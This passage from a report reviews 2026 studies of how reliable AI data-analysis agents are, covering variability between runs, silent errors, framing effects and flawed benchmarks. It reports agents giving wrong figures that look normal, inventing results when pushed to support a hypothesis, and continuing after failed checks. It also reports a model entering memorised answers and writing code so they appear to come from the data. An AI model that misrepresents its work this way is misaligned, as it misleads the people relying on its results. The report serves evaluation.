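Asking a different model may not help either. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on industrial analyses in which an early check sometimes fails and the agent should then stop or change course. For example, a gauge may be too imprecise for its readings to mean anything. No model took the right route in more than 25 per cent of the cases where a check failed, so any two models must both have gone wrong in at least half of them. The scoring is strict, because it counts any forbidden calculation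 as an error even if the final report leaves it out. Experts who read a sample of the reports judged that 47 per cent relied on the invalid evidence in such cases.

### Putting a price on instability

Most managers would accept a slightly lower average in return for steadier results, but it is hard to say how much lower. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for this trade-off and tries it on a simulated supply chain.

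In the simulation, goods pass from producers through a wholesaler to shops and customers. Some producers deliver poor batches of particular products, and customers then buy less. The data has no column for quality, so the agent has to trace the lost sales back through the deliveries and name the combinations of producer and product that caused them. Its score is the number of correct combinations it names, divided by the number of combinations that appear in either its answer or the true list. If the true list has four combinations and the agent names three of them plus one wrong one, it scores 3 / 5 = 0.6.

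The researchers tested 15 configurations, most of which paired the same model at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. They ran each configuration five times in each of four conditions, for a total of 300 runs. The first condition had raw data and a short request. The second added summary tables, the third made the request less ambiguous, and the fourth used a different simulation in which bad quality had a weaker effect.

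The average score was 0.41 in the first condition and hardly changed with the extra tables (0.40) or the clearer request (0.39), but it fell to 0.23 when the signal was weaker. For most configurations, the larger problem was that scores varied between runs of exactly the same task. Some runs achieved perfect scores, so the data contained the answer.

The formula combines the mean score and the CV into what the researchers call business utility:

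business utility = mean score × exp(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

If the mean is 0.80 and the CV is 0.20, the CV raised to the power 0.88 is 0.243, and multiplying that by 2.25 gives 0.546. The exponential of −0.546 is 0.579, so the score is 0.80 × 0.579, or about 0.46. A fairly modest amount of variation therefore lowers the score by more than two-fifths.

| Model and reasoning effort | Mean score | CV | Business utility |
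|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.002 |

(These are averages over the four conditions, so putting a row's mean and CV into the formula doesn't exactly reproduce its last column.)

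The means and CVs are measured, but Łabędzki and colleagues chose the discount. They took the numbers 2.25 and 0.88 from psychology's prospect theory, where these values describe how people react to winning and losing money. Nobody measured what an unstable agent costs a business. A plain proportional discount, 0.80 × (1 − 0.20), would give 0.64 instead of 0.46.

GPT-5.4 at its highest effort comes first under any sensible discount, because it has both the highest mean and the lowest CV. Second place depends on the discount. With the proportional discount, GPT-5.2 would get about 0.41 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.37, which reverses their order. An organisation whose reviewers can spot a bad run in a minute should discount instability less than one whose reviewers need half a day, so it makes more sense to look at the mean and the CV separately than to adopt the formula.

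With five runs, and the standard deviation calculated as it seems to be here, the CV of 2.00 in the bottom row is possible only if four runs score zero and one scores above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort must have done this in all four conditions. Someone who saw only the run that scored above zero would have got the wrong impression of the model.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a CV, the study covers a single business problem, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. The study's most useful result for a buyer is probably that scores can depend heavily on the effort setting, so a test at one setting is a poor guide to performance at another. GPT-5.4 scored 0.87 with extra-high effort and 0.37 with low effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with low effort than with high.

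### Twenty scripts for one statistical problem

A right-or-wrong score does not distinguish a small error from an absurd answer. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) also measured the size of the errors, using a competition that statisticians held in 2016.

Entrants in the competition had to estimate the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. The retailer would have the same problem if it had sent its summer offer to customers it already expected to spend more, since their higher spending might have nothing to do with the offer. Each entrant wrote one script to analyse 7,700 datasets, working from a description of the data without seeing the data itself. Every dataset used the same 58 real background variables, but the organisers had simulated who received the treatment and what happened afterwards, so they knew the true effect.

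Perrett and colleagues gave the original instructions to OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and collected 20 independent scripts. They compared the scripts with the entries of nine expert teams, mainly on two measures.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far the estimates are from the truth. For each dataset, the researchers subtracted the true effect from the estimate and divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which puts all the datasets on one scale. They then squared these errors, averaged the squares and took the square root. Squaring gives large errors more weight. If three errors are 0.1 and a fourth is 2, their average size is 0.58 but the RMSE is 1.0.

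Each script had to give a 95 per cent interval with its estimate. Interval coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true effect, and it should be about 95 per cent if the intervals reflect the uncertainty accurately. Coverage has to be read together with interval length, because a method can always cover the true effect by producing intervals too wide to be useful.

Three of the 20 scripts didn't run. Eight had an RMSE similar to that of the middling expert entries, but their intervals were wider than most of the experts' and covered the truth less often. Four were moderately worse. The other five had RMSEs of about 3; 1,160; 2,570; 112 billion; and 219 billion standard deviations. Statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The script with the highest RMSE had coverage close to the ideal 95 per cent, because its intervals were tens of billions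 of standard deviations wide.

All eight of the better scripts used an established software package for a method called causal forests. The other nine scripts that ran used code written from scratch for a weighting method, and they produced all five of the worst results. An instruction to use a tested package might therefore have prevented those results, but Perrett and colleagues didn't try this.

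### Would a trial run have caught the worst scripts?

The three scripts that didn't run would have been easy to catch. Codex wrote all 20 scripts without running them. An agent that could run its code would have received the error messages and probably fixed the faults.

A trial run would have been less certain to expose the problem in the two scripts with errors in the billions. Both estimate each person's probability *p* of receiving the treatment and use *p* / (1 − *p*) as a weight. Someone with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and someone with 0.99 gets 99. As *p* approaches 1, the weight grows without limit, and neither script caps it. A third script uses similar weights but keeps *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, and its errors stayed moderate. Anyone who saw an estimate in the billions would reject it, but a trial dataset with no probabilities close to 1 could have produced an ordinary-looking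 number. The published averages don't show how many of the 7,700 datasets produced the huge errors.

A trial run would have helped least with the script whose RMSE was about 3, because the script would have finished normally on every dataset. Its printed code has a comma where it needs a multiplication sign, so it adds the number of treated people to a sum over everyone instead of selecting the treated people's results. The average signed error was −2.8, nearly as large in size as the RMSE, so the script must have been wrong in the same direction on most of the datasets. A statistician might have found the estimate implausibly large, but a manager looking at a figure in pounds might not have.

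Testing on data with a known answer would probably have revealed the fault in this script. For example, someone could invent a dataset in which the treatment has no effect and check that the estimate comes out near zero.

The comparison with experts is also somewhat unfair to the model, because each team entered a method it had chosen and presumably polished, while every AI script was a first draft. Perrett and colleagues tested only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, so their rate of eight unusable scripts in 20 is weak evidence about current agents. But their test does show that one model, given the same instructions each time, can produce drafts that range from respectable to absurd.

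### How model choice and framing move a conclusion

In the competition, scripts could be checked against one true effect, but many business questions have several defensible methods and no known correct answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) studied how AI models handle such questions, using almost 5,000 runs.

The researchers used three datasets to study whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views. Four models analysed each dataset, and the researchers fixed the quantity to estimate so that differences in the results could not come from measuring different things. The conclusions still varied. On the television question, even among the runs that passed a validity check, some estimates were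 positive and others negative.

The researchers also varied how they described the task to the agent. One version was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. Two others told the agent to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these made that the agent's main goal. Moving from the "implausible" version to this strongest one raised the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 points on the programming data. Rates of support also differed between models given the same framing, especially on the football and programming data.

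These headline differences come from instructions that few managers would write. The gap between merely sceptical and merely enthusiastic wording was modest. A manager who says she expects the campaign worked probably does little harm, but "find me the strongest evidence that it worked" is closer to the harmful versions. Rerunning the analysis until it gives the answer she wants is also closer to them, because each run may be defensible by itself and the report shows only the last one.

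A separate AI model read the record of every run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. It rejected 23 per cent of runs under neutral wording and 57 per cent under the wording that pushed hardest for support. Removing these runs narrowed the differences between the framings but did not eliminate them. The remaining runs mostly differed in choices that a reasonable analyst could defend, such as which background variables to include.

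A more detailed request seems to help. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the written method of one human team that had studied the football data, the estimates clustered around that team's result. This was a single example, and the agents could still depart from the method where they thought it necessary. But in Łabędzki's supply-chain test, clearer wording made no difference to the average. This is probably because a written method can help an agent choose between defensible analyses, but can't help one that has failed to find the pattern.

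### Human analysts disagree too

The football data came from an earlier study in which 29 teams of researchers studied the same question. Twenty found a significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine did not. When 73 teams later analysed one question about immigration and social policy, they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. So not every difference between AI runs is a fault peculiar to AI.

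Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) made the most direct comparison in *AI "Errors"*. In an earlier project, 164 human teams had estimated six yearly trends from 720 million trades in European stock futures. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions and a description of the data, ran the code it wrote, and collected 158 sets of estimates. The table gives the median estimate and the width of the range containing the middle 80 per cent of estimates.

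| Yearly change in | Median, AI | Median, human teams | Width, AI | Width, human teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2% | −1.1% | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Trading cost | −0.2% | 0.0% | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of trading | −3.7% | −3.3% | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' trading cost | −0.8% | 0.1% | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5% | 0.0% | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0% | 0.0% | 11.5 | 248.5 |

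The AI estimates were less spread out than the human teams' estimates on five of the six questions. On the more complicated questions, they also tended to centre on a different value. In the two questions for which Huang and colleagues list all the choices, all 158 AI runs fitted a straight-line trend, while about three-fifths of the human teams averaged relative changes from one period to the next. About a third of the teams removed or adjusted extreme values, but no AI run did.

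Low variation on five of the questions was a poor guide to the sixth, even though it was one of the simpler ones. The data already marks which trades are market orders, and the human teams largely agreed, yet a tenth of the AI estimates put the change at 120 per cent a year or more. This spread vanished when the researchers recalculated each estimate using only a standard list of analytical choices, so something outside that list must have caused it, plausibly coding mistakes.

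Huang and colleagues call any departure from the human results an "AI error", but they don't claim that the humans were right. Some human teams produced absurd figures, including a fall of more than six million per cent a year. One cause of extreme negative results was averaging daily relative changes and scaling them up to a year, which biases the estimate. Menkveld, in a short post also called *AI "Errors"*, says that treating humans as the gold standard "can be debated", and describes the lack of such extremes in the AI results as a benevolent kind of error.

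AI runs can also agree because they make the same assumption. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents running Claude models ten years of trading data for one American investment fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1 per cent a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. This choice explained 95 per cent of the variation. When 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents did the same task, 34 counted shares, so their answers varied much less. They weren't more accurate, because the question was ambiguous about which measure to use.

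The right comparison therefore depends on the question. Last month's revenue, under a stated definition, has one correct value, so any run that gives another figure is wrong. Human mistakes matter here only when deciding whether the agent is better than the current process. For a question such as whether the campaign raised sales, the fairer benchmark is the range of answers that competent analysts would give. An AI result within that range is no worse than what a firm would get from hiring one analyst, because the final figure wouldn't show that analyst's choices either.

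The human studies compare different teams, whereas the AI studies mostly compare repeated runs of one model. The human studies therefore don't show how consistent a single analyst is, which an employer would care about. A firm that keeps the same analyst will probably get the same definition of sales in July as in June, and can ask her why she chose it. An agent that starts afresh each month may switch definitions without anyone noticing, and the resulting change in the figures can be mistaken for a change in the business.

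Letting the agents confer doesn't seem to solve this. When Gao and Xiao had their agents review one another's reports and revise, the spread of results hardly changed. When they then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, estimates converged among agents that ended up using the same measure, but mainly through copying. On the volume question, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A person who knew why the firm wanted the figure could have specified which unit to use.

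## Analyses that run without failure but are wrong

Rerunning an analysis exposes mistakes that an agent makes only some of the time. To find a mistake it makes every time, someone has to read the finished analysis and work out what the agent did. Several groups of researchers did this in 2026, and reviewers can use their findings to decide where to look.

### Where one agent's silent errors came from

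In *Fail Loudly*, Yan and colleagues audited an existing agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR reviews its plan as it works, but it scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those (69.8 per cent), it delivered a normal-looking result that was wrong. It delivered no answer on only 84 tasks, so these silent failures were almost five times as common as missing answers.

The researchers gave each silent error one main cause. The examples below are invented, apart from the second.

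| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope or selection | The manager asks about shops, and the agent includes online orders |
| Transformation | The agent merges two top-five rankings without saying which rows belong together |
| Calculation | The agent averages the shops' average prices, ignoring how much each shop sold |
| Output | The question asks for a number of customers, and the agent gives a percentage |
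| Fabricated or unsupported data | The agent fills a gap in the July records with made-up values |

In the 25-row table of merged rankings described earlier, only five rows paired the right entries, but every row contained names from the real rankings.

Scope errors were the most common type, occurring in 17.6 per cent of all answers DS-STAR delivered, and transformation errors occurred in 12.4 per cent. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it missed any wrong figures in answers that earned partial marks. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, and a better one would probably make fewer errors. But on KramaBench, one of the three benchmarks, switching to GPT-5.6 Luna raised DS-STAR's score only from 0.48 to 0.53.

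### Checking each operation before it runs

Yan and colleagues' own system, RADAR, tries to turn silent errors into visible ones. It works roughly like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the system catalogues every file. It notes the columns, some typical values and their locations, and whether it read the whole file or only part.
2. When a question arrives, it finds the relevant files and gives the agent extracts from them. It keeps related files together, so an agent that needs ten years of data gets all ten yearly files.
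3. The agent works through eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. It has to name the tables that go into a query, and the system records the columns and number of rows that come out.
4. Before a query runs, the system compares it with these records. It rejects a query that uses a column name found in none of the tables, for example, or one that combines two tables with no pairing rule.
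5. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason, the evidence and a hint for fixing the query. If a query runs but returns nothing, the system inspects the values used for matching and sends its findings along with the empty result. The agent then decides whether to accept the result, because sometimes there really are no matching records.
6. Before accepting a final answer, the system checks that it has the right type and includes any files the task requires.

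A preview can leave out some of a column's values. The system therefore needs a complete list of the column's distinct values before it rejects a filter for a value that isn't there. If the list is incomplete, or the rule doesn't cover that form of query, the system skips the check and lets the query run. This avoids many false alarms but lets some errors through.

With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289 over the same 1,054 tasks, and unanswered tasks fell from 84 to 24. Transformation errors dropped from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent of delivered answers. Scope errors fell only slightly, from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent, and made up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

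This is expected of such checks, because an order date and a delivery date are both valid dates, so nothing in the data conflicts with choosing the wrong one. None of the rules that Yan and colleagues describe would reject the earlier query that counted Birch's order twice, because it joins the tables on a column that exists in both and returns two believable totals.

The researchers also ran RADAR with parts of it switched off. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 without the checks and feedback, and to 409 without the extracts from the files, about as many as DS-STAR had made. Showing the agent what its data contains was therefore at least as useful as checking its queries. Organisations can do some of this themselves by documenting their tables.

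### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent can also run the right analysis and then put the wrong number in its report. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond fabrication*, using a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 scientific articles. An LLM judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. The agents had saved their working files, so the researchers could look for the source of each number and check whether the failures were fabrication, as commentators tend to call them.

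The researchers examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or other figures that didn't report a result. Of the rest, 158 came from the result that the paper described and 53 did not. The agent's files contained 47 of those 53, but as values for something else. The other six had no source in the files, though they may not have been invented, since an agent could have calculated a figure without saving it. The sample deliberately included many numbers that a program could confirm. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers were real values that belonged to something else.

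One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that score belonged to the baseline it was compared with. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an error rate, or the result of a single run as the average of three. For the retailer, the equivalent error would be reporting the North's growth as the South's.

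A reviewer who searches the agent's output for a suspicious number will usually find it, but a match is weak evidence that the number is supported. In the researchers' two samples, this search passed 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. The researchers built a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the number's labels in the files. The program also tries slightly different numbers to see whether they would match just as well by chance.

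The program confirmed 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct. However, it confirmed only about a third of all the correct numbers, and most of the numbers it couldn't confirm were also correct. It could therefore shorten the list a reviewer has to check, but it couldn't show that a number was wrong. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

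Checking only the headline numbers may give false reassurance. The LLM judge checked a few numbers in each paper and rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers highly, but the program could trace only 14 per cent of the numbers in those papers, compared with 76 per cent for one of OpenAI's models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they didn't label enough numbers by hand to be sure.

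Two members of the research team did all the labelling, and scientific papers contain many more similar-looking results than a typical business report, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The team suggests having software insert each figure directly from a saved result, so that the agent never retypes it. This is easy to implement, but the team did not test it.

### Good plans and faulty code

A reported number can be taken from the right output and still be wrong if the code that produced the output is wrong. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, compares an agent's work with a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for a disease that damages central vision. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the data but not the original paper or code. In nine runs it wrote its own analysis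 plan from a list of aims, and in another nine it followed a detailed plan from the researchers. In a further nine it only proposed research questions.

One aim was to estimate how long an eye took to reach good vision. The published analysis used 5,978 eyes for this, but when the agent wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs used 5,794. In at least six of those seven, the code used a strict inequality (such as "more than" where the analysis needed "at least"), which excluded the 184 eyes exactly on the boundary.

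Repeating the analysis would not have exposed this error, because the runs gave consistent results. Nor would the main result have exposed it, because the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years with or without the missing eyes. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to compare the number of eyes with an independent count or notice the inequality in the code.

A good plan didn't guarantee good code either. One of the two best plans said to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, but the agent's code included it. This changed the estimated effect of an eye's starting vision. Each extra five letters on the eye chart raised the rate of reaching good vision by 33 per cent in this run, compared with 43 per cent in the published analysis. The least detailed plan led to an analysis with the right number of eyes and almost exactly the published effect.

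The researchers' detailed plan fixed the missing eyes in seven of the eight runs that finished, but the injection problem came back. The researchers had written in the plan that injections should be left out, and why, but every run that used the plan's data layout included them. A reviewer who read only the plan would have approved all eight runs, yet four of them put the effect between 22 and 26 per cent. The other four came close to the published figure.

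In one run, an error made the wrong analysis look better than the correct one. The code split the records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, and a score for how well the statistical model ranks cases rose from 0.749 to 0.867. In the same run, eyes with better starting vision appeared to keep good vision for a shorter time, the reverse of the published finding. The agent called this paradoxical and offered an explanation, when it should have suspected a mistake.

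None of the original runs tested the assumptions behind the statistical model. When the researchers later told the agent to test them, it did so in 17 of 18 cases. Later tests also showed that one assumption of the published analysis didn't hold for several variables, so departing from that analysis is not always an error. The study used one model, since replaced, and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so its error rates are weak evidence about other agents. But testers can easily check for the boundary error by putting a few records exactly on a cut-off and counting how many the agent keeps.

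### Checks that fail and agents that carry on

An instruction may be enough to make an agent run a check, but the agent also has to act on the result. Peng and colleagues designed DMAIC-Bench to test this. It is named after the stages of an industrial quality improvement method (define, measure, analyse, improve and control). The benchmark has 97 tasks in 15 cases, eight of which are based on reports of real projects. The instructions don't specify which checks to run or which will fail.

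Many of the decisions come in matched pairs, with the same business, request and point in the work. In one version, the data passes the check and the agent should continue. In the other, the data fails and the agent should stop or take a different route. Without these pairs, an agent that always stopped would look careful.

In one case, factory inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye, and no more than 2 per cent should be rejects. Three inspectors judged 20 boards twice each, and their verdicts often differed from the agreed answers. The factory rewrote its criteria and repeated the study. In one version of the data, the lowest kappa in the repeat study was 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, and this benchmark requires at least 0.60, so the agent should go on to analyse the factory's reject rate.

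In another version, the lowest kappa was 0.55 after the rewrite. The inspectors' verdicts were still unreliable, so a reject rate based on them meant little, and the right answer was to say so and stop. All 13 models calculated both kappas correctly but went on to analyse the reject rate. GPT-6 Astra noted that the new criteria had not made the inspections reliable, then calculated a reject rate of 1.25 per cent, which a hurried manager could easily read as meeting the target.

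Across all the matched decisions, the models chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when they should have continued (95 per cent interval 86 to 97) and 19 per cent of the time when they should not have (8 to 30). No model got both versions right at more than seven of the 40 decision points.

The agent usually had the information it needed to avoid the wrong analysis. In 272 of the decisions where it should not have continued, it had correctly reported the result of the failed check, but it still made the wrong choice in 201 of them (74 per cent). In 174 of those 201 cases, the agent's record listed the failed check before the forbidden analysis. This order doesn't prove that the agent saw the result and ignored it, because a single script can run both calculations. A sensible precaution would be to make the agent run the check alone and read the result before it writes any more code.

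### Why the experts' figure was lower

The 19 per cent figure is a harsh measure of cautious reports, because the scoring program penalises every forbidden calculation, even one presented with a caveat. For example, GPT-6 Astra's report on the circuit boards opened with an instruction to the factory not to certify its reject performance, and labelled the later figures as descriptive only.

Peng and colleagues therefore asked certified quality experts to read a sample of reports from 11 of the models. The sample included 40 decisions where the agent should not have continued. The program had marked 32 of these as errors, but the experts found that only 17 of the 32 reports contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. The other 15 omitted the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted. After weighting the sample to represent all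 such decisions, the researchers estimated that conclusions or recommendations were based on invalid evidence 47 per cent of the time. The interval is wide, from 31 to 61 per cent, because the sample was small and came from only 12 cases.

The experts also found problems where continuing was correct. In 30 per cent of those decisions, the report claimed more than its evidence supported.

The more relevant figure depends on how an organisation uses the output. If a manager reads the whole report, 47 per cent is closer to the risk. If a dashboard or another agent takes only the calculated values, the warning may be lost, so the program's stricter count is more relevant.

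Neither figure shows that agents are worse than people, because nobody has tried the tasks without AI for comparison. People are not always strict either. In a private collection of 155 real projects, only 16 of 63 studies of measuring equipment applied one of the rules that the benchmark enforces.

### Telling a model that it may stop

The models may have assumed that a complete report was expected, because the standard instructions didn't say that stopping early could count as finishing the job. To test this, Peng and colleagues added a paragraph saying that a project that stops at a failed check is complete, and that continuing past a failed check earns nothing.

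When models had permission to stop, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions where it should not continue rose from 23 to 79 per cent, but its accuracy where it should continue fell from 82 to 67 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23 per cent on the first kind of decision, and the other 12 models all remained below 50 per cent, so a tendency to finish the job can't fully explain the errors.

The researchers then tried several instructions on these two models, using 32 paired tasks with three attempts each. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

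| Instruction | Astra, should not continue | Astra, should continue | DeepSeek, should not continue | DeepSeek, should continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 81 | 19 | 78 |
| Permission to stop | 70 | 70 | 19 | 79 |
| The same permission, reworded | 70 | 73 | 28 | 82 |
| A rule against analyses whose checks have failed | 33 | 40 | 44 | 77 |
| The rule plus automatic reminders | 47 | 50 | 49 | 81 |

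Permission worked well for Astra but did little for DeepSeek. The rule, which also listed the main kinds of check, helped DeepSeek with almost no downside but halved Astra's accuracy in cases where it should have continued. An organisation can't assume that an instruction that makes one model more careful will do the same for another, or will still work after an upgrade.

The low scores may also be partly specific to these industrial tasks. In a smaller test on genetics data, three OpenAI models correctly stopped in 62 of the 72 cases where they should have. The instructions for those tasks set out the checks and the consequences of failing them. When the researchers left out the consequences, the number of correct decisions on the models' first attempts fell from 20 out of 24 to 17, with the whole drop coming from one type of genetics study. Because both the field and the instructions differed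 from those of the industrial tasks, the comparison can't show how much the clearer wording helped, but it suggests that the 19 per cent figure is not a fixed property of current models.

### Tests in which stopping is correct

A typical set of test questions has an answer for every question. An agent that never stops can get full marks on such a test, and the organisation will learn nothing about what it does with bad data. The test therefore needs some tasks with missing, broken or unsuitable data. Each should have a twin in which the data is sound. For the retailer's question about its summer campaign, the pairs might look like this:

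| Problem | The agent should continue | The agent should stop or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The sales records cover every shop all summer | Half the shops have no records for July |
| Broken data | Customer numbers match between the sales and marketing tables | One system has changed its numbering, and few customers match |
| Unsuitable data | Similar shops without the campaign provide a comparison | Every shop began the campaign on the day of a price cut |

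The request should be identical in both versions and shouldn't hint at the problem. In the last row, an agent can still report that sales rose, but it can't determine how much of the rise came from the campaign. Someone who knows the business has to decide in advance which answers are acceptable, and a second person should confirm the decision. The experts who reviewed DMAIC-Bench agreed with its label in 39 of 40 cases where the agent should not continue, but in only 16 of 20 where it should.

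When some data is missing, the agent should sometimes still complete the rest of the task. Peng and colleagues built 12 variants in which the agent can't get one piece of data that a side analysis needs. The agent can still do the other work, and a good report includes those results and states what is missing. A similar test for the retailer could withhold the customers' ages and ask for both total sales and sales by age group. Any figures by age would then be invented or taken from the wrong column.

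Cases where the agent should stop and cases where it should continue need separate scores, because an agent that always does one or the other still gets half marks on a balanced set of pairs. It also helps to record whether the agent stopped, continued with a clear warning, or continued without one. Continuing with a warning may be acceptable for a draft that an analyst will read, but not for a figure that goes straight into a budget.

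The right amount of caution depends on how often the data is bad. If ten of every 100 requests have unsuitable data, each request involves one decision, and Astra's rates from the full set of tasks apply, then with the standard instructions it handles about two of the ten bad requests correctly and 74 of the 90 good ones. With permission to stop, it handles about eight of the bad ones and 60 of the good ones. The organisation avoids six bad analyses but loses about 14 good ones. This is worthwhile only if acting on a bad analysis does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as mishandling a good request, which is probably true for a decision about next year's marketing budget but may not be for a routine sales chart.

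## Whether benchmark scores and AI graders can be trusted

Most of the scores so far come from public benchmarks, and an AI model did some or all of the marking in several of those benchmarks. A high score may mean that a model analyses data well, but it may also mean that the model saw the answers during training, guessed them without opening the data, or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key.

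### Answers the model has seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's questions or answers. *DSGym* reports a clear case from QRData, a set of statistics questions that come with data files. One question asks which group of migraine patients was more often free of pain 24 hours after acupuncture. When the researchers withheld the file, the model searched for it, found nothing and recognised the trial as a textbook example. It then entered the results from memory (10 of 43 treated patients and 2 of 46 in the control group) and wrote code to calculate the percentages, so its correct answer looked like the result of analysing the data.

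Keeping the answers secret only partly solves this problem. DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about payments data, withholds its answers but publishes what each entrant answered and whether it was correct. To grade an experiment in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) used these files to work out the answers to 401 of the questions. Ye also sent results to the official grader, whose marks matched Ye's on 382 of the 401. This is not evidence that any developer trained a model on the files, but anyone collecting training data from the web could have picked them up.

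A developer can also fit a system to a benchmark without training a model on it. DABStep's questions are variations on 113 basic ones, with different names, months and thresholds. Ye found that 12 of the basic questions account for half the benchmark. The team behind the top-ranked system wrote helper functions and checked them against the benchmark's answers, which the rules allow. That system scores 89.95 per cent on the hard questions, while simpler entries from Google, Adyen and Hugging Face score about 20 to 26 per cent. The top system would suit a firm that asks the same 113 questions, but its ready-made functions don't help with questions its developers didn't anticipate.

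### Questions that need no data

*DSGym* tested models on three benchmarks with the data files withheld. If the questions depended on the data, scores should have dropped to roughly the level of guessing. They fell by 86.8 per cent on DAEval, but by only 44.4 per cent on DiscoveryBench and 40.5 per cent on QRData. After a 40.5 per cent fall, a model that scored 60 with the files would still score about 36 without them.

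Memory only partly explains why models can answer questions without the data files. One QRData question asks whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical, which a model can infer from the name. Others are multiple choice, so a model will sometimes guess right. The researchers therefore tested five leading models on each question without the files and removed the questions that at least three answered correctly. Accuracy on QRData then fell for every model, by up to about 21 per cent.

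Part of that fall is automatic, because the filter removes questions that most of the models answer correctly. It probably removes some good questions too. If five models guessed at random on a question with three options, the filter would remove it about one time in five.

An organisation can check its own test questions for contamination by removing the data files and asking the questions again. If a question is about revenue and the revenue data is gone, the model should say that the data is missing. But a low score without the files doesn't rule out contamination, because a model may remember which method suits a well-known dataset and still need the file to apply it.

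### Mistakes in the answer key

*DSGym* also reviews the benchmarks and reports questions that nobody could answer properly. One QRData item asked which of two causal claims was more likely, but both claims were "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain". A DAEval item asked for a p-value that was missing from its answer key. Other answer keys require too much precision. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) describes a task in the DA-Code benchmark where the agent reported an average price of 400.75 and was marked wrong because the key had 400.7475035663338.

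An answer key can also be technically right but unhelpful. One DAEval question asks which numerical variable has the strongest correlation with countries' happiness scores, and the expected answer is their happiness rank. Claude Sonnet 4 excluded the rank, on the assumption that it was derived from the score, and answered GDP per capita. The question covered all numerical variables, so *DSGym* reasonably counts this as a failure to follow instructions. But the expected answer wouldn't help a manager, because the rank only restates the order of the scores.

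Database-query benchmarks have more serious problems. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited two of them, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, which check whether a model's query returns the same result as a reference query written by a person. An AI agent examined each example, and SQL experts then checked everything it flagged and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples (52.8 per cent) and in 76 of the 121 Spider examples with public answers (62.8 per cent).

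The most common cause was that annotators misunderstood the data or tables. Some joined two tables and counted the duplicated rows, the same mistake that doubled Birch's order. Others lacked background knowledge. They took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten, or assumed that Formula 1 drivers listed as "+1 Lap" had not finished the race.

To measure how errors in BIRD affect scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random examples, corrected the 48 that contained errors, and tested 16 query-writing agents on the original and corrected versions.

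| Agent | Rank with original answers | Rank with corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

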